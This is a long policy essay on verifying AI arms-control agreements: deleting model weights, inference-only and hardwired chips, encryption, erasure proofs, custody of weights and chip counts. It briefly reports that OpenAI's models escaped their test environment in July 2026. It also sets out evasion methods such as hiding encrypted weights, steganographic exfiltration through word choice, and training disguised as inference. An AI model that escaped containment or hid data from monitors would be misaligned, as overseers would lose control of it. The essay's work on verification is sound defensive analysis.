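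The gain would also shrink if open-weight models kept improving. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out, and the model matched Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index. The essay's author wanted Fable 5.1 destroyed. If Anthropic had destroyed it in September, the public might still have had a model of similar general ability two months later, unless Moonshot needed Fable 5.1's outputs to build Kimi K3.1 Pro. An agreement centred on deletion would therefore have to stop new open-weight releases above a certain level of ability, including those of Chinese companies that have made such releases a large part of their business.

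Supporters of deletion can fairly object that months are a crude measure of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. Progress sometimes comes in jumps, and AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If a similar jump separates the best open-weight models from the frontier, deleting a few models could remove a dangerous ability that no downloadable model yet has. Raschka also notes that laboratories may reach a given score in private before they release a model, so the true lag may be longer than public releases suggest.

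The Chinese lag may also grow. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that it could reach nine months, because the United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers had improved their defences against distillation. On the index Tom's Hardware cites, Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47, but part of that gap comes from a recent change in the index's method that lowered Chinese scores.

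Most users would lose little from a deletion, since they would go back to models similar to those they had a few months earlier. Developers would lose more, because few customers will pay extra for a closed model that is no better than a free download, and open-weight models are already cheaper to run. AISI calculated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic might fight a deletion agreement as hard as the owners of data centres would fight one on chips.

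### Theft and ageing

Deleting model weights prevents anyone from stealing them later. If a leading power scrapped its chips but kept its weights, it could barely use its best model, while a thief with plenty of chips could run thousands of copies. The thief could also remove the safeguards and run the model in secret, as anyone can with an open-weight model. However, deletion does nothing about copies that have already been stolen. If a foreign intelligence service had taken the weights earlier, an honest deletion would leave that service as the only holder of the model.

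Deleting a model is also worth less in a race, because newer models soon surpass it. The essay's list of models to destroy dates from September, and by 17 November Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index, well above the 337 that Kimi K3.1 Pro had needed to match its predecessor. A leader in a race could offer to delete a model that it was about to replace anyway. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic has already set 9 November 2027 as the earliest date it might retire Fable 5.2. Negotiators would therefore want an agreement that covered every model above a set level of ability, including models finished after the signing.

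If an agreement banned training more capable models, the best existing model would remain the best for as long as the ban lasted, which could be decades under MIRI's proposal. Deleting its weights would then be a lasting sacrifice, which rivals would have good reason to value. But a hidden copy would also stay at the frontier for all that time, while the leader's declared chips wore out. The leader would therefore have much more to gain from secretly keeping a copy than it would in a race to train better models.

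## The case for allowing only approved models on registered chips

A leading AI power would have to prove that no copy survives if it agreed to delete its weights, and it would lose the income from its chips if it agreed to scrap them. A third kind of agreement would let it keep most of both, but inspectors would register its chips, and those chips would run only models on an agreed list. A copy of a banned model might survive, but its owner would have few chips to run it on.

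The agreement would have to stop registered chips from training new models and from running existing models that aren't on the approved list. *The Closing Window* (2026), like MIRI's draft, would permit inference on today's models and add the second restriction only if it were needed. If a catastrophically dangerous model appeared, governments would either look for forbidden work, such as the design of biological weapons, or verify that chips ran only approved models. Given this year's results on hacking, a rival could reasonably want both restrictions from the start.

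### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from American, British and Canadian institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired pause" in training. Two of them, the Berkeley statistician William Fithian and the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the proposal in an interview with Nautilus. Under the proposal, factories would stop making training-capable chips, the general-purpose kind that Nvidia sells and that OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra, and make inference-only chips instead. Developers could still sell access to existing models, but over time they would have fewer and fewer chips for training new ones.

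Holliday says that an inference-only chip restricts certain operations that training needs. The differences between inference and training suggest which ones. Inference sends data through the network in one direction, while training also sends the error back, so the chips must store intermediate results and compute a correction for every weight. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that during training every processor must also share its results with every other before the next step can begin, so a frontier run needs tens of thousands of processors that communicate as one system.

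A designer could make an inference-only chip by leaving out the circuits that compute corrections to a model's weights during training, or by slowing the links between chips. The links cannot be removed entirely, because the largest models do not fit in one chip's memory and must be spread across several. Stratechery notes that fast arithmetic, plentiful memory and good links help with both training and inference. Ordinary processors therefore do both well, so an inference-only chip has to be made deliberately bad at training.

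Holliday claims only that the new inference chips would be impractical for training, however many someone had. But part of modern training is itself inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A cheater could run the attempts on permitted inference chips and save a small hidden stock of training-capable chips for updating the model. Holliday adds that the inference chips could also be set to run only models that have passed safety standards. That would block most of this trick, because the attempts have to come from the new model as it changes, and that model would not be on the approved list. A cheater could still collect an approved model's answers and use them to train another model, which is called distillation.

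### Retiring the old chips

Changing what factories make would not affect the training-capable chips that companies already own. Fithian would have governments register the vast majority of these chips and verify that they are not being used for training, or that their owners have configured them to make training hard. He expects most chips to be easy to find, because companies leave records when they make them, sell them and write them off against tax. A business that hid $10 million of computers from the tax authorities would lose a large deduction. This is a good argument about companies, but a weaker one about a government that wants to hide chips, since that government also runs the tax office.

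In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint ran in English, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say that owners would phase out the old chips once production of inference-only chips had grown enough to replace them. Some old chips could remain in "scientific preserves", internationally controlled sites where researchers would declare their work openly. The three concede that states might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently complete census of the old chips.

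*Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), a paper on verified pauses, gives a strong reason to retire old chips as well as watch them. It points out that if both sides obey a pause but keep adding compute, a side that later cheats will reach the frozen frontier sooner. Suppose a dangerous model is a million chip-years away and the leader has 500,000 chips, so breakout would take two years. If its stock of chips doubles twice during the pause, breakout takes six months. If the leader instead retires a fifth of its remaining training-capable chips each year and cannot replace them, it has about 205,000 left after four years, and breakout takes almost five years. Inspectors would gain warning time each year, at least if algorithms did not improve.

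### Why about ten years

The proposal has a time limit because training would keep getting more efficient, and each gain lowers the number of chips a cheater needs. Holliday speaks of a pause of "maybe 10 years", and the newspaper article speaks of a decade or more, depending on how fast efficiency improves.

Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, and writes that going significantly further would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. It would be hard to hide that much hardware or pass it off as an inference business.

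If such a run takes 300,000 chips for a year and algorithms keep improving about threefold each year, the same run would need only about five chip-years after a decade, which 16 chips could supply in four months. If efficiency improved by 50% each year instead, the run would still need about 5,200 chips for a year. The ten-year figure is therefore believable only if progress in algorithms slows greatly.

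Algorithmic progress would probably slow, because researchers test new algorithms by training models with them, and they would have fewer chips to train on. *The Closing Window* would also restrict research that raises general AI capabilities or makes it easier to train across scattered sites. But existing models running on inference-only chips could keep generating new algorithms throughout the pause, and a hidden laboratory could test the most promising ones. Eichengreen and his co-authors accept that cheating could become easier to hide as training gets more efficient.

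### What the plan assumes of Washington and Beijing

Fithian and Holliday studied only the case in which the United States and China both want a pause if each can verify the other's. They do not assume that the two countries trust each other. Fithian thinks a handful of governments could slow a country that refused to pause, because so few companies can make the machines and parts that chip factories need, but he says imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one with it.

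Holliday suggests that the United States could pause alone for a while, which might get China interested. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also see value in starting with the United States. In *How to pace the US frontier*, they argue that slower American progress would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from and less worth stealing. Neither source claims that a pause by one country could last ten years.

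Some of the proposal's reassurance suits Washington better than Beijing. Fithian says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI, so China would find it very difficult to cheat on the scale that matters. By the same reasoning, the United States would find it easier. If 2 per cent of each country's chips escaped the census, the United States would have much more uncounted hardware. A Chinese negotiator would therefore need a more complete count of American chips than an American negotiator would need of Chinese ones.

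The newspaper article also argues that the two governments would be playing a repeated game, in which a government that cheats gains now but loses the benefits of later cooperation. That loss deters cheating only if the game continues afterward. *Agreements Have a Clock* concludes that, between equally capable countries, a pause holds only if a short secret lead is not enough to be decisive. A government that thought a few months' lead would permanently decide the contest would have little reason to fear losing later cooperation.

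### Chips that hold a single model

The strictest version of the plan would use chips that can run only one model. An ordinary chip reads a model's weights from memory, so its owner can load a different model at any time. A factory can instead build an approved model's weights into the circuit itself. The owner could not load another model, train on the chip or remove the model's safeguards by changing its weights.

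Model-specific chips already exist, according to Eichengreen and his co-authors, but frontier models change so quickly that few buyers want them. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a new processor for small models, likewise describes model-specific chips as lean and fast but obsolete as soon as the model changes. A pause on new frontier models would remove that drawback.

Cost is another obstacle. A factory prints a chip's circuits by shining light through patterned plates called photomasks, and a large model needs many chips with different patterns. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) estimated that the obvious way of building OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 120 billion weights, into silicon would require at least $6 billion of photomasks. It proposed putting the weights in the pattern of the metal wiring, so that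 the different chips could share most of their masks. That cut the estimated cost by a factor of 112, to about $54 million. These are estimates for a design, and a frontier model with a trillion weights or more would probably cost several times as much. A large developer could still afford it if the model stayed in use for ten years.

If each registered chip could only ever run one approved model, an inspector could limit the number of copies of that model by counting chips as they left the factory. For example, if a company ordered enough chips to run 5,000 copies, the inspector would know that those chips could never run more than that, or run any other model.

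The original weights file still exists, however. The developer needed it to order the chips, and the designers and the factory would have had to work from it too, so more people might hold the weights than before. A well-equipped laboratory might also recover the weights from a stolen chip by stripping it layer by layer under a microscope. Built-in weights can prove how many copies of the model the approved chips run, but they provide no evidence about copies of the file.

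*Exstill* proposes a commercial compromise: a chip that fixes the architecture, meaning the sequence of calculations a model performs, but leaves the weights loadable, so a customer can install a new model of the same design without buying a new chip. This would be a loophole in an arms agreement. A leader could load the weights of any banned model that fitted the approved design, and developers often keep much the same design from one version to the next.

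### Locking weights to registered chips

Replacing the chips now in data centres would take years, so an agreement would need a way to restrict them in the meantime. One option is to encrypt the weights. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip where nobody can read it, and the developer stores the model in encrypted form. When an operator starts the model, a server confirms that the chip is on the register and sends it a decryption key that no other chip can use. The chip then decrypts the weights in protected memory that the machine's owner cannot access. Nvidia's H100 already offers a form of protected processing called confidential computing, which companies use to keep a cloud provider from seeing their data.

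Encryption is useful against thieves, who could not run the file they stole. It is much less useful against the leader, which trained the model and had the unencrypted weights first. For existing models, a rival would still need to know whether an unencrypted copy survives. For future models, the chips could encrypt the weights throughout training so that no unencrypted copy ever left them. The two governments could then each hold half of the key, so that neither could run the model without the other's consent. But the rival would have to believe that the chips had no back door, and an American company designed most of them.

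### Checking what is in a chip's memory

Inspectors could also check which model a chip is running. The idea goes back at least to *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit's proposal for enforcing limits on large training runs. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory for an inspector to retrieve later. The chips' owner would keep records of each training run and use them to prove how the weights were produced.

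A list of approved models makes the inspector's task simpler, since the snapshot only has to match something on the list. The chip could report a hash, a short code computed from all the weights that changes if any of them changes, so the inspector would not have to see the weights. A matching hash proves only that the approved model was there, and a cheater could still train another model in the spare memory or between snapshots.

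How tight the checks would need to be is the subject of *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post about detecting training that someone disguises as inference. Its author would be confident that the checks slowed training substantially only if they met at least one of three thresholds:

- The operator proves that declared work accounts for more than 95 per cent of the chips' computation.
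- Something wipes the chips' memory every few minutes. Inference can resume by reloading the approved weights, but a half-trained model would be lost unless the cheat could save it elsewhere.
- Inspectors recompute the chips' outputs strictly enough that less than 0.01 per cent of the outgoing data could carry hidden messages. Chips that are training together have to exchange large amounts of data, so this would starve them.

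The author knew of no prototype that reached any of these levels. Even at the first level, a leader with a million registered chips could divert 5 per cent of their computation, equal to 50,000 chips. This would slow the leader, as the author says, but it could still train another Astra, which on Fithian's estimate would take at least eight to twelve months.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. The report found that states could eventually verify rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips, but that many of the technologies did not exist yet or had never faced a determined attacker. More than a year later, Fithian said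 the verification tools were still under development.

If inspectors could not control which model ran, they might monitor how people used it. AI companies already run classifiers, programs that scan requests for forbidden uses. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that adding AI research to the list of forbidden uses would be easy, but that proving to foreign inspectors that the classifiers cover all use would be very hard.

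### One loose copy and a few loose chips

All these methods work only on chips that the inspectors know about. Someone with an unencrypted copy of a banned model and enough unregistered chips to run it escapes the whole scheme. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* says that because inference takes relatively few chips, its method would give high confidence only if inspectors covered virtually all the relevant clusters. *The Closing Window* accepts that governments would have to bring even small clusters into monitored sites if those clusters could run a catastrophically dangerous model.

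*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) is more hopeful, at least about new chips. It says that chips are easier to divert, for example during transport, when a cheater needs fewer of them, but it finds no cluster size at which tracking fails completely. Secret factories cannot make frontier AI chips today. This does not help with chips that left the factory before tracking began.

Fithian replies that any argument about verification should begin with how much cheating would matter. If each copy of a banned model needs about 50 chips, a leader that kept the model and hid 1,000 chips could run only 20 copies, though that would still worry a rival that feared a single cyberattack.

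A leader could also hide chips from an agreement to scrap them, but the declared chips would be gone for good. If the leader instead kept 990,000 declared chips and promised to run only approved models on them, a flaw in the encryption or the memory checks could let it run unapproved models on all of them at once. The rival would be relying on security technology that nobody has yet built to the required standard, and the leader's own engineers, who know the chips best, would be the most likely to find a flaw.

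### Restraint or relinquishment

It is debatable whether a leader that accepted such a scheme would give anything up. It would keep its best models and, if they were on the list, could run them on as many chips as before. It would promise not to train better ones, but that is restraint rather than giving up something it already has.

Whether the leader gives up a capability or only promises not to use it depends on the hardware. If only software enforces the list of approved models, a leader that quit the agreement could remove the software and be back at full strength within days. If it had replaced its training-capable chips with inference-only ones, it would need new chips before it could train at scale again. A pause built into the hardware would therefore begin as a promise, which the rival would have to rely on in the early years, and become a loss of capability as the leader scrapped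 its old chips.

The rival may object even more strongly to the list of approved models. If it included the leader's newest models, the pause would preserve the leader's advantage for a decade, and Beijing might view it as Moscow viewed the Baruch Plan. Eichengreen and his co-authors also warn that the developers of the approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators restrained them.

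Negotiators could avoid this by setting a ceiling on the capability of approved models. If the list included nothing better than the best open-weight model, the leader could not run its better models on any registered chip, and its rival would not have to search for the deleted files. With a higher ceiling, the rival would be agreeing to stay behind for as long as the pause lasted.

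## Whether deleted weights can be shown to be gone

If an agreement leaves the leader with many usable chips, its rival needs to know that no copies of the deleted models remain. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, which can be copied quickly. In *Memory Wipes*, a post for the engineering firm Amodo Design, samdorey filled a one-terabyte drive with data in about an hour and 35 minutes, even though the drive slowed badly after the first 12 gigabytes. Storing a copy is cheap. *Proof of retention*, a post that urges developers to preserve their retired models, puts the cost of storing a multi-terabyte model at a few hundred dollars a year.

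An owner can hide a copy of the weights by encrypting it, so that it looks like random data, and storing it among a company's ordinary encrypted backups. The key can be as short as 32 bytes, which fits on a slip of paper. The owner could also round each weight to half a byte, which halves the file and often does little harm to the model's abilities.

### Why no test can rule out a copy

Inspectors cannot tell whether a leading AI power has deleted a model or kept a hidden copy unless they find the copy. Suppose two powers each agree to delete a model. One deletes every copy. The other first copies the file to a drive, locks the drive in a safe, and from then on does exactly what the first power does. Inspectors who question both powers, watch them wipe their disks and test their machines will get the same answers and measurements from each, because the drive in the safe doesn't affect any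 of these checks.

Cryptographers have long known that deleting a digital file does not prove that no copy remains. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare an encrypted message to a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe unopened can no longer read what is inside, but someone who returns or deletes an encrypted file may have kept a copy that they can read if they later get the key.

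Inspectors cannot check copies of a file against factory output, as they can with chips, but they can prove that a particular machine is empty and make it hard to take a copy in the first place.

### Proving that one machine is empty

In 2010, Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, showed how to check from a distance that a small device has erased everything it held. They wanted to clear malicious software from cheap sensors. The basic version has three steps:

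1. The inspector's computer generates random data exactly as long as the device's whole memory and sends it over.
2. The device writes the random data on top of everything it holds.
3. The device sends the data back, and the inspector checks that it matches.

Nobody can compress truly random data. If a device receives enough of it to fill its memory and later returns all of it, the device must have kept all of it in memory, which left no room for anything else.

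Sending all the random data back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also designed a version in which the device replies with a short checksum. Calculating the checksum requires a key, which is the last stretch of the random data, so the device cannot start until it has received and stored the rest. With an ordinary checksum, a dishonest device could update the result as the data arrived and throw the data away. On a wireless sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data to the device took about 59 seconds and the fastest checksum took another 28.

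The inspector can save more time by checking a random sample of memory blocks. If a cheat has kept its own data in 1 per cent of the blocks, 512 random checks will miss it with probability 0.99<sup>512</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent. (Perito and Tsudik give 0.06 per cent, apparently a slip.) A whole model is much easier to catch. One terabyte of weights takes up a fifteenth of a server with 15 terabytes of storage, so the chance that all 512 checks miss it is far below one in a trillion.

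The proof assumes that the inspector knows how much memory the device has, that nobody has altered its hardware, and that the device gets no help from any other machine during the test. These assumptions are reasonable for a cheap sensor. But a leading AI power could secretly add storage to its own servers, and Perito and Tsudik remark that software checks cannot in general defeat altered hardware.

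The method has worked on small machines. In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) tested seven such protocols on three devices, each with less than a megabyte of memory. They found the protocols feasible, although slow devices could take several seconds, and no protocol was best in every setting. They also call the 2010 security proof informal. In this research, erasing means overwriting. Making data unrecoverable by a forensic laboratory is a separate and harder task, and a rival worried about forensic recovery would probably ask the leader to shred the drives.

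### From one machine to a data centre

The assumption that the machine gets no outside help is most problematic in a data centre, where very fast links connect the servers. A server could send the weights to its neighbour, pass the erasure check and then copy them back.

*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three erasure protocols that remain secure even if the device is not isolated and has an accomplice elsewhere. The inspector times each reply, so an accomplice that is too far away cannot supply the answer in time.

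At Amodo, samdorey applied one of their designs to AI hardware. The inspector sends a short random seed, and the machine fills its memory with data made by running the seed through a long series of hashes, each depending on earlier ones. The inspector then asks for randomly chosen pieces. The machine must answer within about a millisecond, which is long enough to read a stored piece but not to recalculate a missing one. A first trial wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory in a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, as well as its attached drive.

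From speed tests on a server with Nvidia H200 chips, samdorey estimated that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. Wiping its 15 terabytes of disks as well would take more than 24 hours. These are early estimates scaled up from smaller tests, and samdorey has corrected one error in the calculation.

The inspectors also have to wipe every connected machine at the same time or cut the links between machines during the test. Otherwise, the leader could move the data around ahead of them. A timing test alone may not be enough. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing test over the network can tell one server's memory from its neighbour's.

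A wipe also leaves a little memory untouched, because the machine needs some to run the test. Once the software is small enough, samdorey expects less than a gigabyte or so to remain unwiped on a system. That is far too little for a frontier model, but a cheat could split the file across 10,000 systems and store a terabyte with only 100 megabytes on each. Inspectors would have to check this memory separately, for example by comparing its contents with an approved copy of the operating software.

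Restoring the data centre afterwards may be harder still. A leader that keeps its chips will want its older models and its customers' data back, so it must store them somewhere else during the wipe. Inspectors can compare the older models with registered hashes, but they can't easily inspect the customers' data, which is private and often encrypted. An encrypted copy of the banned model could be hidden in it. Proof of erasure is therefore most useful for machines that the leader is handing over or can leave empty.

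### Deletion that quantum physics can certify

Nobody can normally prove that data has been deleted, but Broadbent and Islam found an exception for data stored in qubits, the basic units of quantum information, which generally cannot be copied.

A sender can write a bit into a qubit in two ways, and reading it the wrong way destroys the bit. In one quantum encryption scheme, the sender writes a long string of random bits, some in the first way and some in the second, and records which is which. The bits written the first way produce a mask that hides the message, and the others serve as a check. To delete the message, the recipient reads every qubit the second way and reports the results. The recipient does not know which qubits carry the mask, so it cannot single them out to preserve. If the report matches the sender's check bits, the recipient has almost certainly destroyed the mask and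 could not read the message even if it later obtained the key.

The scheme for certifying deletion needs only simple quantum equipment, but it can't prove to a rival that a leading AI power has deleted its weights. It works because the recipient has never seen the message in readable form. The leading power trained the model, so it had the weights as an ordinary file from the start. It could encode them in qubits, provide a perfect certificate that it had deleted the qubits, and still have the file.

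The size of the weights and the need to run them are further obstacles. The mask must be as long as the message, so a terabyte of weights would take at least eight trillion qubits, which the holder would have to preserve until deletion. Today's chips also could not run the model without first turning it back into ordinary data. Broadbent and Islam leave making such encrypted data usable to future work.

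Later work has made the scheme more practical for its original purpose. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) considers a user who uploads encrypted data to someone else's quantum server and later wants proof that it was deleted, and studies versions in which the user needs no quantum equipment. An AI leader could use something similar if it deposited encrypted weights with an international body and later wanted them destroyed. That would protect the leader from the international body, but the rival would learn nothing about the leader's own copies.

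### Custody from the first day of training

Inspectors have a better chance of confirming that a model's weights are gone if they can watch it from the start of training, because many copies exist by the time a developer releases it. A leader that runs 20,000 instances of a model has the weights in the memory of 20,000 groups of chips, perhaps in several companies' buildings. It also has backups and the intermediate versions, called checkpoints, that it saved during training. Even an honest leader may be unsure that it has found every copy.

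Custody means that the leader trains the model at a few declared sites and accounts for every copy from the first checkpoint onwards. One of Cankaya's example treaty rules would have developers register only a cryptographic fingerprint of each checkpoint with at least one independent body, so the weights would stay secret. The register would also stop a leader from deleting a weaker model and claiming it was its best one.

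*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends using strong security to keep weights from leaving a data centre and monitoring it closely. How well this works depends on how much data the site must send out, and a training site can manage with very little. If inspectors capped its outgoing link at one megabit a second, a terabyte would take about three months to leave, and the steady traffic would be conspicuous.

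A site that serves customers must send out much more. If a million users each receive 80 bytes of text a second, the site sends a terabyte every three and a half hours. A cheat could hide the weights in that traffic, for example by using each choice between two equally good words to encode a bit. Cankaya proposes that devices on the network cables record fingerprints of everything that passes, so that a secure facility could later recompute a random sample of the answers and look for discrepancies. If the checks left less than 0.01 per cent of the traffic available for hidden data, the strictest threshold proposed for catching disguised training, smuggling out a terabyte would take about four years.

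People can also carry data out. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, so the site would need searches at the door and strict control over who can plug anything into the machines.

Developers already have their own reasons to guard weights, chiefly the risk of theft. In 2024 researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, set out five levels of security for model weights, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop. RAND has since detailed two of the levels. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organised cybercriminals and disloyal insiders, which developers could adopt within six to 12 months. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a site meant to withstand the most capable states, with links that physically carry data in only one direction. The technology exists, but limited connectivity, fixed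 software and restricted access make such sites impractical for most uses. RAND suggests them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Both reports propose what developers should build, so they offer little evidence of how well any laboratory protects its weights today. OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment in July 2026, which is not encouraging, although the controls that failed were not protecting stored weights.

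Even perfect security against theft would not reassure the rival, because the leader would run the system. Inspectors would therefore have to control part of it, including the outgoing links. The leader would have to accept foreign monitors next to its most valuable secret for as long as the model existed.

Nobody kept custody records for GPT-6 or Fable 5.1, so no inspection that starts now can show how many copies their developers made. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists weight security among the measures that must start early. It also recommends interviews and whistleblower protection, which could help with older models. But one trusted engineer can copy the weights in an afternoon, so there may be no other witness to interview.

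### When regulators order a model deleted

Regulators have already ordered companies to delete models. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, issued such an order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. The order covered "any algorithms or equations" that came "in whole or in part" from the data (Wilf-Townsend 2025, *The Deletion Remedy*). Similar wording has appeared regularly in FTC orders since. When Wilf-Townsend wrote, no court had ruled on the remedy and no statute dealt with it specifically.

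Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, supports model deletion but thinks the FTC's version could be grossly disproportionate. A company might have to destroy a huge model because a tiny part of its training data was unlawful, even if that part added nothing to the model's value. He wants courts to consider how culpable the company was, what each side and the public would lose, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough.

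An arms agreement would need wording almost as broad as the FTC's. Otherwise a leading power could delete the named file and keep a slightly retrained version, or a smaller model distilled from it. But Wilf-Townsend's objection would also apply. Developers use their models to write software and to produce training data for the next ones, so a rule against everything derived "in part" from a banned model might cover most of a company's later work. Negotiators could limit the rule to descendants above a set level of ability.

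The legal cases are of little help in showing how a rival state could prove deletion, because the FTC has powers that a rival lacks. It can demand documents, question employees under oath and take a company to court. A company that hides a model from the FTC is hiding it from its own government, whereas a leading power that hid one from a rival might have help from its intelligence services, and any employee who exposed the copy could face prosecution at home.

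### What an unproven deletion is worth

A rival could still benefit from a deletion that it cannot verify. The leader could no longer sell the model or let thousands of staff use it, since a product with the deleted model's abilities would reveal that a copy remained. Only a small group of people could use a hidden copy, and only on machines that inspectors were not watching.

Cankaya's draft uses a fitting concept from cryptography, the covert adversary, which will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. Cheating is not worthwhile for it when the probability of being caught, multiplied by the resulting harm, exceeds the gain. If exposure would hurt the leader ten times as much as a hidden copy would help it, a detection chance of just over 10 per cent would deter it.

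Storing a secret copy of the weights creates almost no chance of detection. The risk comes from using it, which takes chips, electricity and people who know what they are running. If regular use carried a 10 per cent chance of exposure each year, the leader would have about a 65 per cent chance of being caught over a ten-year pause. A leader that kept the copy as insurance and never ran it would face a much lower risk, but it would get no benefit until it decided to break the agreement.

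Inspectors who find a copy may not be able to tell whether it was kept deliberately or is a forgotten backup. Cankaya warns that an agreement will collapse if the parties treat every technical fault as a deliberate violation, and that deterrence will weaken if a cheat can pass off violations as faults. One answer would be to give the leader a period to report stray copies without penalty, and to treat any copy found afterwards as a breach.

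A rival that fears a single cyberattack should concede very little for the deletion of an existing model. If it fears large-scale use, the deletion is worth more, provided inspectors can account for most of the leader's chips. Deleting a model held in custody since its first checkpoint would justify a larger concession in either case.

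## How many chips could stay hidden

Most agreements described so far depend on counting chips. A rival needs to know how many chips the leader has left after scrapping some, or how many machines could run a secret copy of a deleted model. To establish the count, the leader would declare its chips, and inspectors would compare the declaration with production and sales records. They would then visit the declared sites, search for undeclared ones, and witness the destruction or storage of any surplus.

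### The size of the stock

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, which estimates them from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together own over 70 per cent. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips.

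American companies also build data centres abroad, so the chips they own are not all in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of its research, includes an October estimate, based on customs records, that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

These shares apply to a stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, and sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales grow at that rate in 2026, the stock will reach around 50 million by the end of the year.

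The public figures are too rough for an arms agreement. Most of the intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, and the figures leave out smaller manufacturers and do not subtract retired chips. Honest counts can also be wrong. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that an error over Oracle's chips had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent, until April. Inspectors with access to the manufacturers' books would get better figures, but nobody has ever counted the existing stock chip by chip.

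### Declaring the chips

The leader would begin by listing each chip's type, location and, where possible, serial number, much as MIRI's draft requires. Even an honest leader would struggle to get the list right. The companies that use the most chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so the owners would have to declare them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists other owners outside the big cloud companies, including dozens of smaller cloud firms, state-backed projects, national laboratories and businesses that buy their own machines.

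Timing is another source of error. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and it can then be weeks or months before the chips are running in a data centre. If the estimate of 50 million is roughly right, manufacturers have been shipping about 600,000 H100-equivalents a week in 2026. A register that was two weeks out of date could be off by more than a million H100-equivalents worldwide. The parties would probably have to halt deliveries on an agreed day and count everything, including chips in warehouses and on lorries.

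### Comparing the list with sales

Inspectors would next compare the leader's list with factory output to draw up a material balance, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from production through resale, because its survey found no reliable way to detect every data centre of concern.

*How to Catch a GPU* shows how far this kind of reconciliation gets with public information alone. Of 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to a named company. Another 1.1 million belonged to Chinese customers, and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. According to the paper, further work could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

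The figure of one million is a judgement, since nobody has done the further work. Untraced chips are not necessarily hidden. Most are probably in the data centres of small cloud companies that Epoch AI had no reason to investigate, and a government could order those companies to report their chips.

Smuggling gives better evidence of how many chips can disappear from the records. The United States has banned exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

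Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and press investigations alleged had been smuggled, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers on China's grey market by the chips each seemed to sell, which gave about 700,000. The two estimates are fairly close, which is somewhat reassuring, although several cases appear in both sets of evidence. The weakest input is the share of smuggling that gets detected. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, influenced by figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

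One of the alleged cases shows how comparing imports with inventory can reveal a discrepancy. Epoch AI quotes a press report that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 or so went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

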